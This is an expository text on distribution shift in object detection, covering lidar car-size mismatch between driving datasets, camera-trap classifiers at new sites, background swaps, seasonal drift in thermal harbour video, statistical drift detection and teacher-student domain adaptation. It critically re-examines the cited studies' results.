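Physical size matters most for detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in metres. Such a detector outputs a three-dimensional box with a length, width and height. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained the lidar detector PointRCNN on each of five driving datasets and tested it on the others. The AP values below are for unobstructed cars within 30 metres, with a required IoU of 0.7 in three dimensions:

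| Test dataset | Where recorded | Average length × width × height (m) | AP, trained on KITTI | AP, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 | 27.7 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 | 13.3 | 38.1 |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 | 51.8 | 87.3 |
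| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 | 11.9 | 85.3 |

The loss was just as severe in the other direction, where the detector trained on Waymo scored an AP of 13.1 on KITTI. The detector trained on Lyft, whose cars are closer in size to Waymo's, scored 64.7 on Waymo.

The detector found most of the cars behind these low scores. Suppose a predicted box measures 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.5 m and lies entirely inside a true box of 4.8 by 2.0 by 1.8 m. The volumes are 9.36 and 17.28 m³, so the IoU is 9.36/17.28 = 0.54. This is below the required 0.7, so the car counts as missed even though the detector found it. Even a perfectly centred box fails if each side is more than about 11% too short.

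Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering the required IoU on KITTI. At thresholds below about 0.4, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The researchers also gave every detected car its true dimensions while keeping its position and direction. This raised the KITTI detector's AP on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1, close to the 85.3 of the detector trained on Waymo. For Argoverse, this test overstates the effect of the shift, because true dimensions also raised the score of the detector trained on Argoverse, from 57.8 to 77.3.

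A lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars it was trained on. When a car is seen only from behind, the same points are likely to belong to a longer car in Phoenix than in Karlsruhe, which makes the difference in car size partly a concept shift.

### Correcting the boxes with an average

Wang and colleagues propose a correction, statistical normalisation, that needs only the average car size in the new place. They subtract the old average from the new one, add the difference to the size of every labelled car in the original training scenes, stretch the laser points inside each box to fit, and continue training on the altered scenes. From KITTI to Waymo, the difference is 0.91 m in length, 0.49 m in width and 0.26 m in height. A simpler method adds the difference to each predicted box without changing the detector.

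| Method | AP, KITTI to Waymo | AP, Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Adding the difference to predicted boxes | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Statistical normalisation | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Further training on ten labelled scenes from the new place | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Training on the new dataset | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Statistical normalisation recovered 41.4 of the 73.4 points lost between KITTI and Waymo without using any labelled scenes from the new location. Using ten labelled scenes recovered more for this pair, but for detectors trained on KITTI and tested on Argoverse and nuScenes, the two methods were within about two points of each other.

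Wang and colleagues say the simpler method overcorrects because the detector already adjusts its boxes slightly to the points it receives. The error seems to be mainly vertical. When they scored the boxes from above, ignoring height, the simpler method raised the KITTI-trained detector's AP on Waymo from 45.2 to 86.1, slightly more than statistical normalisation did.

Developers may not have measurements of cars in the new place, so Wang and colleagues also tried sales figures. Cars sold in the United States were on average 0.75 m longer, 0.14 m wider and 0.26 m higher than those sold in Germany. Correcting with these differences worked slightly less well than correcting with averages from the datasets, but much better than no correction.

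Some of the difference between the datasets also seems to come from the labels, because the other datasets' boxes are on average 0.37 m wider than KITTI's, more than twice the difference in the sales figures. Wang and colleagues checked the boxes and found that most fitted the laser points tightly. But Waymo labels all kinds of vehicles as cars, while nuScenes labels some Ford F-Series pickups as trucks. A developer who takes the average from sales figures should therefore check that the figures cover the same vehicles as the labels.

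## Camera traps placed in front of new backgrounds

Cars in Karlsruhe and Phoenix differ in size, but a model can also fail on a familiar kind of object when the background changes. Ecologists run into this problem with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect movement or heat, usually from a passing animal. No photographer frames the pictures, so there is no photographer's bias. But because the camera stays in place, all the images from one site show the same rocks and trees. Many show nothing else, because wind and rising warm air also trigger the camera.

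### Random splits and splits by site

Splitting camera-trap images at random puts the same backgrounds in both the training and test sets. Often the same animal appears in both sets too, because one trigger can produce several pictures about a second apart.

Suppose 90% of the animals at site A are coyotes and 10% are bobcats, the proportions are reversed at site B, and each site supplies half the images. A classifier that relied only on the rocks in the background, labeling every image from A "coyote" and every image from B "bobcat", would be right 90% of the time on a random split. At a third site with equal numbers of both species, it would be right half the time, because the rocks are the same in every image and it would give them all the same label.

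A real classifier uses both the scenery and the animal's appearance. Suppose a blurred shape is three times as likely to come from a bobcat as from a coyote. At site A, coyotes are nine times as common as bobcats, so the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of a coyote and "coyote" is the better answer. At a new site that looks like A but has equal numbers of both species, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a bobcat, but a classifier that relies on the scenery still answers "coyote". Training encourages this reliance because it lowers the total penalty at the training sites.

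*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 journal articles on automated analysis of camera-trap images. Of these, 61 split their data by site, keeping every image from some sites out of training, and another 63 tested on a different dataset, a later period or other cameras at the same site. Another 61 relied on a random split alone, and 16 had no quantitative test of generalisation. The share of studies that test beyond their training data has not risen since 2020. One detector in the review scored 96% when related images had leaked into the test set, but 26% in the field.

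### Twenty sites in the American Southwest

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) built a dataset to measure this loss. They chose 20 camera locations at random from one region, so that the species would stay the same while the scenery changed. The dataset has 57,868 images, each labelled "empty" or with one of 15 animal classes. They trained models on images from ten locations, tested them on nine new ones, and used the remaining location to decide when to stop training. They also tested the models at the ten training locations, using images from even days for training and odd days for testing, which kept seasonal changes out of the comparison.

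The experiments used one classifier trained on whole images, another trained on animals cropped to their bounding boxes, and two versions of Faster R-CNN. The table gives error as a percentage. For detection, this is 100 minus the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50. In the sequence columns, only the most confident prediction from each burst of pictures counts.

| Task | Single images, familiar sites | Single images, new sites | Sequences, familiar sites | Sequences, new sites |
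|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying whole images | 19.1 | 41.0 | 17.7 | 34.5 |
| Classifying cropped animals | 8.1 | 19.6 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Detection, ResNet-101 | 22.9 | 29.8 | 15.2 | 15.9 |
| Detection, Inception-ResNet | 22.4 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 14.6 |

The classification error more than doubled on single images from new sites. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so label shift probably does not explain the increase. More pictures from the same sites would not have helped much. When Beery and colleagues used all the training images instead of a quarter of them, accuracy on cropped animals at new sites rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, although they expect the gap between familiar and new sites to narrow with far more than ten.

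Researchers still use the dataset, sometimes for harder tests. *WildIng* (2026) pairs it with images from the Serengeti to measure transfer between continents. Alsini lists a test of this kind, in which a model that matches images with text was 84.8% accurate on African images and 16.2% on American ones. The animals also differ between continents, so new backgrounds account for only part of such a drop.

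### Why the detector lost less

Beery and colleagues report that detection error increased by 30% and classification error by 115% on new backgrounds. The contrast is smaller in percentage points. The ResNet-101 detector's mAP fell by 6.9 points, while the classifier's error rose by 22.0 points on whole images and 11.4 points on cropped animals. The detector still had the smallest drop in performance, as far as mAP and classification error can be compared.

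The paper does not test why detection transferred to new backgrounds better than classification. The likeliest reason is that detection requires less detail. The scoring rule for sequences checks whether the box fits the animal, regardless of species. Fur and legs look much the same in front of any rocks, but telling a bobcat from a domestic cat, a confusion the paper shows, depends on details that darkness or an odd pose can hide. The detectors were also pretrained on COCO's varied photographs, but the classifier was similarly pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining alone may not explain the difference.

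Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it halved the number of percentage points the classifier lost at new sites. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the classifier's input, which is always shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, so the larger size may explain part of the improvement. The error on cropped animals still more than doubled at new sites. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and the animals passed at different distances and angles. Other surveys provide stronger evidence that the scenery matters. In one that Alsini describes, cropping raised the F1 score in unfamiliar habitat from 0.27 to 0.73.

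Losing less did not make the detectors good. They reached a recall of 95% only at a precision of 1%.

### Finding the animal first and naming it second

If detection transfers better than classification, one detector could serve many regions, and each project would only have to train its own classifier. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed using a general detector to find the animals and a classifier trained on a smaller set of local images to name the species.

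The detector became MegaDetector, which Microsoft's AI for Earth team released in 2019. It detects animals, people and vehicles. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) offered competitors a Faster R-CNN version, and later versions use YOLO models. Its developers trained it on millions of images from many projects. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) quotes MegaDetector's creator, Dan Morris, as saying that people use it mainly to remove blank images from large surveys.

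*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared four systems on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. Two of them find the animal first and then name it in a second step. The other two are YOLO detectors that do both in a single step, and they were trained on the same regional images as the first classifier in the table.

| System | Images with an animal found | Species correct |
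|---|---|---|
| MegaDetector v6 and a regional classifier | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| MegaDetector v5a and SpeciesNet, a global classifier | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x, one step | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x, one step | 75.5% | 54.7% |

The one-step detectors mainly failed to find the animal. When they found one, they named it correctly 72% of the time. SpeciesNet found the animals but gave a species for only 57% of the images. It often gave a broader label instead, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, which Fergus counted as wrong because it would not alert a ranger waiting for buffalo.

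The detection figures are probably somewhat too high. An image counted as "found" if the detector drew any animal box with a confidence of at least 0.25, even if the box was around a bush. All the images contained animals, so the test cannot measure the false alarm rate. The regional classifier had not been trained on these images, but they come from public collections, and Fergus does not rule out that MegaDetector was trained on them.

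Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images*, avoid the last two problems. They ran MegaDetector v6 on 30,609 images from 15 cameras in a Chinese mountain forest that was not in its training data. About 65% of the images were empty. They set a very low confidence threshold and filtered out weak boxes that stayed in exactly the same place from one frame to the next. The system then missed 0.56% of the images with animals or people, but it kept 37.8% of the empty ones, about 7,500 images that someone would have to look through.

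The benefit of broad training is clearest when a local model and MegaDetector are tested in the same new environment. In Alsini's review, a YOLOv5 system trained at one site in a temperate forest had an accuracy of 0.96 there, but 0.47, no better than guessing, in semi-arid heathland with the same type of camera. MegaDetector had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98 at the heathland sites, though its task did not include identifying the animals.

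MegaDetector does not work everywhere. Zhang and colleagues cite a study from Arctic Alaska in which it missed 69% of the images with animals at a confidence threshold of 0.25. They give no reason, but a possible one is the use of time-lapse cameras, which Alsini mentions. These cameras photograph at set intervals and often show animals too small for the model to detect. *Habitat sharing and interspecies interactions in caves used by bats* compared MegaDetector with six months of manual analysis in the Republic of Congo. The model found every animal except insects and bats, a major limitation in these caves, and raised false alarms in 2.3% of the photographs.

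The second step must still work in new places, and even a test on held-out sites can overestimate how well it does there. The regional classifier in Fergus's comparison had an average F1 score of 0.991 on animals from held-out sites in the projects that supplied its training images. The two-step system scored 0.902 on the three datasets from other projects, although this figure includes animals that MegaDetector missed and covers fewer species. A few hundred local images per species can recover some of the loss. For 15 species in Australia's Wet Tropics, Alsini reports an F1 score of 0.909 in new areas for a global classifier further trained on local images, compared with 0.839 for a model trained only on local ones.

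Detecting animals in two steps also takes longer. On a processor comparable to a laptop's, Fergus measured 3.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 seconds for the one-step detectors. Both Kenyan projects that use his alert software still run the one-step YOLO26x. At one of them, an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a shared well.

### Separating objects from their backgrounds

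When a camera trap moves, the scenery, the light and the distance to the animals all change at once. Zlotnikov and colleagues changed only the surroundings in their COCO experiment, in which new backgrounds raised misses by 90% to 227%. They built the images as follows:

1. Take a COCO image with a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, such as a dog, a bus or a chair. There were 1,079 of these.
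2. Cut the object out along its outline and shave one pixel off the edge, which removes traces of the old background.
3. Choose 30 photographs of places in which a detector finds no objects, ranging from scenes where the object rarely appears to scenes where it is common.
4. Paste the object into each, soften its edge, adjust its brightness by up to 15% to suit the new scene, and blur it slightly.

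The five detectors kept between 78% (RF-DETR) and 93% (YOLO26) of their original AP on these images.

Photographs of other places increased misses more than a plain background did. In a larger test on 4,952 images, a plain colour background increased misses by 13% on average, although YOLO26 missed slightly fewer objects than before. Photographs of other places increased misses by 46% on average in the same images, but this figure covers one chosen object per image, while the 13% covers all objects. The detectors therefore do not seem to need a familiar scene very much. A natural scene may increase misses more because it suggests other objects, or because its textures hide the object's outline.

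To see whether training could reduce the damage, Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 altered ones. Each version of the model received one kind of alteration. Adding objects on swapped backgrounds raised the share of AP that the model kept on such backgrounds from 34.6% to 38.5%, which recovers about 6% of the loss. Other alterations worked much better against the change they imitated. Training on rotated objects, for example, raised the share kept on rotated objects from 59% to 82%. (The published YOLO26 had kept 93% of its AP on new backgrounds, so the retrained models were either much weaker or faced a much harder test.)

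On 990 unaltered images, the model trained with swapped backgrounds scored an AP of 0.899, against 0.877 for ordinary training. The paper also reports 18% fewer misses, but in every row of its results, the AP and the number of misses per image add up to exactly 1, so these look like one measurement reported twice. Every other alteration also helped on unaltered images, even enlarging objects. Adding the altered sets meant about 9% more training steps. The paper doesn't include a model trained with 11,000 ordinary images repeated instead, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra steps.

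The paper's claim that training on background swaps also protects best against other changes rests on an uneven comparison. The paper averages the retrained model's results over four kinds of change, but the ordinary model's over those four plus swapped backgrounds, which are by far the hardest. Over the same four, retraining raises the average share of AP kept only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

Pasting can still help when the new images resemble those the detector will see in deployment. The drone developers put drones in front of towns and sky for this reason. Zhang and colleagues cut animals out of confident detections, rotated and resized them, and pasted them into empty images from the same survey. Training a classifier with these images reduced the share of animals it missed by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points on their four datasets.

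### When the background helps

Using the background sometimes improves accuracy. At site A in the invented example, three out of four of the blurred shapes are coyotes, but a classifier that ignored the site would call them all bobcats. A project that will only use the cameras it trained on loses accuracy by discarding this information.

The loss at new sites is greatest when the animal is hard to see. Beery and colleagues list darkness, motion blur, distance, branches in front of the animal, camouflage and animals too close to fit in the frame as causes. Biologists who can't identify such an animal look for a clearer picture in the same sequence, and the same approach helped the detectors. When only the most confident box in each sequence counted, the ResNet-101 version lost 0.7 points at new sites instead of 6.9. Neighbouring frames are still useful context in a new place because a clear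 view of the animal helps whatever the background.

Cropping also discards context. The regional classifier in Fergus's comparison receives every animal at 224 by 224 pixels, with a 20% margin around the box, which leaves little to indicate the animal's size. Its most frequent error was labeling impala as common duiker, a much smaller antelope. The missing scale may contribute to this, though many of the classifier's errors were in infrared pictures taken at night, which are hard for other reasons.

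Developers can also keep the context outside the model. SpeciesNet filters its predictions by the camera's country, which the user updates when the camera moves. In the bobcat example, developers would train a classifier to use only the animal's appearance, then multiply its odds by the local frequency ratio, 9 to 1 at site A and 1 to 1 at the new site. This requires knowing the ratio, which nobody may have measured yet at a new site.

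Empty pictures from a fixed camera can also help identify false alarms. After MegaDetector proposed a box, Zhang and colleagues compared its contents with the same patch of an empty image from the same camera, taken at about the same time on that day or a neighbouring one. If the two patches looked alike, the system treated the box as a false alarm. In the Chinese forest, this reduced the share of empty images that were kept from 37.8% to 8.5%, removing about 5,900 false alarms. It also raised the share of missed images from 0.56% to 1.77%, losing about 130 more pictures of animals or people. The method needs no prior knowledge of the site, but it relies on the scenery staying the same between the two pictures. The researchers expect more errors when light, weather or moving vegetation changes the scenery.

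## Harbour cameras that watch one scene for months

Camera-trap classifiers lose accuracy at new sites, but a detector can also lose accuracy at the site it was trained on, because the weather and seasons change what a fixed camera records. Few datasets cover enough time to measure this. For *Seasons in Drift* (2021), Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues filmed the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, with a thermal camera from May to September 2020 and from January to May 2021. They kept a two-minute clip from every half-hour, for a total of 298 hours.

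A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it works at night and shows no faces. The Aalborg images are small (384 by 288 pixels) and uncalibrated, so a grey level does not stand for a fixed temperature. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) explains that the cheaper thermal cameras show each temperature relative to the coldest and warmest in view.

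Suppose a thermal harbour camera shows the coldest thing in view as 0 (black) and the warmest as 255 (white), with grey levels spaced evenly between them. On a winter day, temperatures in the scene range from −10 to 20 °C, so a person whose coat is at 14 °C has a grey level of 204 and a quay at −4 °C has 51. On a summer day, they range from 15 to 40 °C. A person at 30 °C now has a grey level of 153 and a quay at 35 °C has 204, so the person appears darker than the quay instead of lighter.

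Between these two states, the person and the quay sometimes give off equal radiation and the person almost disappears. Engineers call this thermal crossover. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) lists it among the factors that make thermal drone detectors unreliable. The best detectors it compared missed more than 40% of their targets.

Nikolov and colleagues call the changes at the harbour concept drift, though most of them are covariate shift.

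### Training on a day, a week and a month

Nikolov and colleagues trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN to detect people. They took the training frames from the coldest day (13 February), the week starting that day, or the whole of February. Each training set and each test set had 100 labelled frames. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.50.

| Detector | Training period | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
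| YOLOv5 | Day | 80.1 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
| YOLOv5 | Week | 79.4 | 45.4 | 48.6 |
| YOLOv5 | Month | 79.3 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Day | 67.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Week | 67.4 | 27.9 | 30.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Month | 64.0 | 25.6 | 31.8 |

Every version lost between 26 and 40 points outside winter. For both detectors, the version trained on a single day scored highest in all three test months, which contradicts Nikolov and colleagues' conclusion that frames from a longer period made all their models better and more stable. The differences are small for test sets of 100 frames, so the safest reading is that spreading 100 training frames over a month brought no visible benefit.

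The August test frames date from 2020, six months before the February 2021 training frames. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the season, not how a detector's performance changes over time after deployment.

### Temperature, humidity and sunlight

Nikolov and colleagues correlated the F1 score on each image with the weather at the time. For YOLOv5, the correlation was 0.26 with both temperature and humidity. For Faster R-CNN, it was 0.35 with temperature and 0.46 with humidity. Squaring these correlations shows that each factor on its own accounts for about 7% to 21% of the variation in scores. Rain and wind had little measurable relation to the scores.

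They also ran Granger tests, which check whether past weather helps predict later scores, and concluded that temperature and humidity have a strong causal relationship with performance. This is doubtful for the detectors, because none of the three versions of the test showed an effect of temperature on Faster R-CNN, while all three showed an effect of day and night.

Johansen and colleagues had far more labelled frames. For a public challenge in 2022, they labelled people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in 1,689 clips from the same camera. Teams trained on the same day, week or month in February, but here the longer periods also supplied more frames. The scores are lower than those above partly because they use COCO's stricter averaged metric. The monthly weather averages come from Nikolov and colleagues.

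| | Jan | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 16.4 | 12.9 | 16.9 | – |
| Sunlight (W/m²) | 24 | 99 | 67 | 257 | 256 | 270 | 198 | – |
| Baseline (YOLOv5), day | 15.5 | 14.3 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Baseline, week | 29.6 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Baseline, month | 30.7 | 28.5 | 20.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
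| Winning team, day | 30.5 | 30.2 | 30.7 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 23.1 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| Winning team, week | 37.1 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 31.6 | 45.4 |
| Winning team, month | 41.4 | 37.3 | 34.1 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 47.8 |

The baseline's score fell by about half from January to May, while the winning team's fell much less. The winning team combined several trained models and linked boxes across neighbouring frames, which raised the confidence scores of people detected only weakly in one frame. Increasing the training data from a day to a week helped a lot, but increasing it to a month helped less. On the month track, the second-place team trained only on the week's frames because adding more had not improved its results.

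Johansen and colleagues report that mAP fell as temperature rose, and rose with humidity. They suggest that humid air tends to come with cloud, which makes the scene look more uniform. Sunlight may also affect scores. July was cooler than June and August, but it had the most sunlight and the winning team's lowest score on every track. Seven monthly averages are weak evidence, but sunlight could plausibly make a quay hotter than the people on it. Nikolov and colleagues left sunlight out of their correlations because it varied with the other weather measures.

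September does not fit any of this. The winning team got its best results that month when it trained on a week or a month of data, but September was one of the baseline's weaker months. Johansen and colleagues offer no explanation.

### Later versions of the dataset

Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues (2025) released a larger version of the dataset, *LTDv2*, with weather records for each clip, including solar radiation. According to the RWS workshop's *Challenge* (2025), it has a million frames and over 6.8 million boxes. The workshop ran a new contest on it from 17 October to 7 December 2025 and scored entries on overall mAP and consistency over time.

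Fourteen teams reached the final phase of the challenge. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures still depended on the month, and that badly placed boxes and wrong classes were prominent errors.

After the 2022 contest, its organisers recommended networks that adjust to each image. Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026) built one in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*. Their detector contains several sub-networks, called experts, and chooses among them based on the image's appearance. On LTDv2 and a second thermal dataset with simulated drift, it had the highest accuracy in their comparison and ranked more consistently from month to month than single larger models.

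### Noticing a shift without labels

Monthly scores require labelled frames from every month, and so do checks on box positions and sizes like those for the drone dataset. An operator usually has only the video. It is still possible to compare the pictures themselves:

1. Run the training images through a network and keep the features it computes for each, a list of numbers.
2. Do the same with a window of recent frames.
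3. Compute a distance between the two sets, or run a two-sample test. The test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance is too large or the probability too small.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one feature at a time. With two features and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, each feature gets a limit of 2.5%, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Another measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares all the features at once:

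MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here k is a similarity between two images, x and x′ are training images, and y and y′ are recent ones. If the average similarity is 0.8 among training images, 0.9 among recent ones and 0.5 between the two sets, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the two sets had the same distribution, MMD² would be close to 0.

Nikolov and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on February frames. It rebuilds images unlike those frames less accurately. Its mean squared error was 0.0042 in January, 0.0109 in April and 0.0147 in August. They combined this error with temperature, humidity and time of day, and trained two outlier detectors on the February values. They dated the start of the drift to 5 March, based on the first run of seven days with many outliers.

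They then labelled 100 frames from the following week, added them to the 100 from February and retrained. YOLOv5 rose from 48.6 to 66.4 in April and from 48.3 to 61.1 in August. Faster R-CNN gained 13.5 points in April but only 2.0 in August.

These gains do not show that the alarm came at a good time to retrain. Retraining doubled the number of training frames, and YOLOv5 also improved by 7.6 points in January, a month much like February. Adding another 100 February frames instead, or 100 frames from another week in spring, would have separated the effect of the alarm's timing from the effect of more data.

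### Delay against false alarms

A larger window makes a test more sensitive but takes longer to fill. In *Addressing Generalization Failure in Deep Detection Models for Fishing Trawler Video Analytics*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues measured this on surveillance video from fishing boats. They trained YOLOv5 models on most of the footage and held back scenes with fog, darkness or other difficult conditions. AP fell sharply on those scenes and less on a second test set from a competition's organisers. For each window size, they drew 1,000 random windows from each kind of footage and counted the alarms.

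The table below shows what their results would mean at the harbour. Its first and last columns are based on an assumed rate of one frame per second from each two-minute clip, or 240 frames an hour.

| Hours to fill the window | Frames | Alarms, ordinary footage | Alarms, milder shift | Alarms, difficult scenes | False alarms in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 2 |
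| 2.1 | 500 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 37 |
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 16.4% | 6.2% | 100% | 28 |
| 8.3 | 2,000 | 12.1% | 86.7% | 100% | 10 |
| 10.4 | 2,500 | 8.1% | 99.9% | 100% | 6 |

The average wait for an alarm is the time to fill a window divided by the chance that the window triggers one. For difficult scenes, the average wait with 100-frame windows is 0.42/0.052 = 8 hours, because most windows miss the shift. With 500 frames, the wait falls to about 2 hours, but there is more than one false alarm a day. With 2,500 frames, false alarms drop to about one every five days, but fog may have lifted before the window is full. For the milder shift, the average wait is 43 days with 500 frames and 10 hours with 2,500.

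An operator could also use windows of 500 frames and wait for two alarms in a row. This would leave about four false alarms in 30 days and still catch difficult scenes within about 4 hours if successive windows were independent, but at a fixed camera they aren't, since one moored ship can set off both alarms. The rates in the table also come from random windows, which mix frames from different times, so the rates for consecutive frames would probably differ.

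### Monitoring tools for drone imagery

Developers can take such tests from open-source libraries. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (November 2026) compared three libraries, Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD, for use with drones. They trained image classifiers, not object detectors, on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on two others. On the harder of the two, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

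Alibi-Detect and NannyML test for shift in windows of images, which here contained 16, 32 or 64 images each. They generally detected the shift more often in larger windows. Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 images. This test adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative curves instead of taking only the largest gap. NannyML's Hellinger distance rarely detected the shift in windows that small. The detection rate is calculated only from shifted windows, so a tool that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

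PyTorch-OOD scores each image separately. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on the harder collection. AUROC is the probability that a random shifted image gets a higher alarm score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | What it examines | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of shifted images | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | Classifier's output | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.15 |
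| MSP | Classifier's output | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.25 |
| NCI | Internal features | 0.726 | 88.0% | 0.67 |
| ReAct | Activations | 0.732 | 83.9% | 0.69 |
| ASH | Activations | 0.713 | 84.5% | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis | Internal features | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.71 |

These methods take at most 4 milliseconds, but if set to catch nearly every shifted image, they would also flag more than 80% of ordinary ones.

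The window tests detect shifts better but take longer to compute. Computing time also depends on the software and hardware. The same Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML. Two of Alibi-Detect's tests, one of them MMD, ran on a graphics processor (an Nvidia Tesla T4) and took less time than the other window tests, which ran on an ordinary processor. A drone's onboard computer may be slower than either. The measured times leave out the wait for the window to fill, which is often longer than the computation. At one picture per second, a 64-picture window takes 64 seconds to fill.

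### Alarms without losses, and losses without alarms

A statistical test responds to any difference in the features, including differences that do not affect the detector's performance. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found this problem in ordinary trawler footage. Frames from a short stretch of video look alike and cover only a small part of the training distribution, so a standard two-sample test detects a shift even though the detector works as well as before. They therefore compared new frames only with the most similar training frames, but the test still flagged up to 16% of windows of ordinary footage.

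The harbour alarm of 5 March may have been early in the same way. In the 2022 challenge, the baseline trained on February data scored 28.5 in March, only 2.2 points below its January score, and the large losses came from April onwards. An early alarm is useful if it leaves time to collect frames, but it does not mean the detector has begun to fail.

Missing a real drop in accuracy is the more dangerous error. A person of 10 by 20 pixels fills 0.2% of an Aalborg frame. If thermal crossover makes five such people indistinguishable from the quay, under 1% of the pixels change, and whole-image features may hardly change while recall drops to zero. Nikolov and colleagues also found that the autoencoder's error correlated strongly with the performance of all their other models except Faster R-CNN, so the error would be a poor guide to that detector's accuracy.

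No test on images alone can reveal concept shift in the narrow sense. If the harbour authority decided that people on boats no longer count as intruders, the correct labels would change but the images would not. Monitoring the detector's output helps a little, since a sudden drop in the number of bounding boxes is a warning, but a quiet evening also causes a drop. Determining whether concept shift has occurred requires some labelled frames.

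### Learning from the camera's own video

Domain adaptation tries to recover lost accuracy with unlabelled images from the place of use. (Domain generalisation has to manage without any.) A common method uses two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student, which both start with the weights learned from labelled frames:

1. The teacher runs on a new frame, and its boxes above a confidence threshold, say 0.8, become provisional labels, or pseudo-labels.
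2. The student sees the same frame with stronger changes, such as blur or altered contrast, and trains to reproduce those boxes. It also continues to train on the old labelled frames.
3. The teacher's weights θ move slightly towards the student's:

θ_teacher ← 0.999 · θ_teacher + 0.001 · θ_student

After 1,000 steps, the teacher's original weights still contribute 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the average. This slow averaging smooths out the student's errors on single frames. The changes in step 2 train the student to recognise people in harder pictures than those the teacher labelled, so the pair can outperform the original detector.

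Adapting with unlabelled images raised mAP by 4.7 points in one scenario for the robot that moved to a new environment. At the harbour, Nikolov and colleagues measured only the effect of retraining with labelled frames, and the best teams of 2022 relied on pretrained networks and data augmentation.

Wrong pseudo-labels can make the teacher worse. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a loop in which noisy labels distort what the network learns, and the distorted network produces noisier labels. A fixed camera makes this worse because the same mistake can recur in every frame. Suppose the sun heats a bollard until the teacher gives it a score of 0.82 as a person. The student then gets 5,760 wrong examples of the same bollard in a day, one from each frame. It learns to score the bollard higher, and the teacher's score then rises too.

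Missing labels do similar damage, because the student treats every unlabelled person as background. Suppose the teacher misses 40% of people, and each round of training multiplies that share by 1.1. After five rounds, the model misses 64% of people. If the first teacher had missed 5%, the model would miss only 8%. Raising the confidence threshold keeps more bollards from being labelled as people, but it also leaves more people unlabelled.

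The threshold also works only if a given score remains equally reliable over time. If 95% of boxes above 0.8 are people in February but only 70% are in August, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 30% at the same threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore include calibration, the agreement between confidence and correctness, among the properties that adaptation has to preserve.

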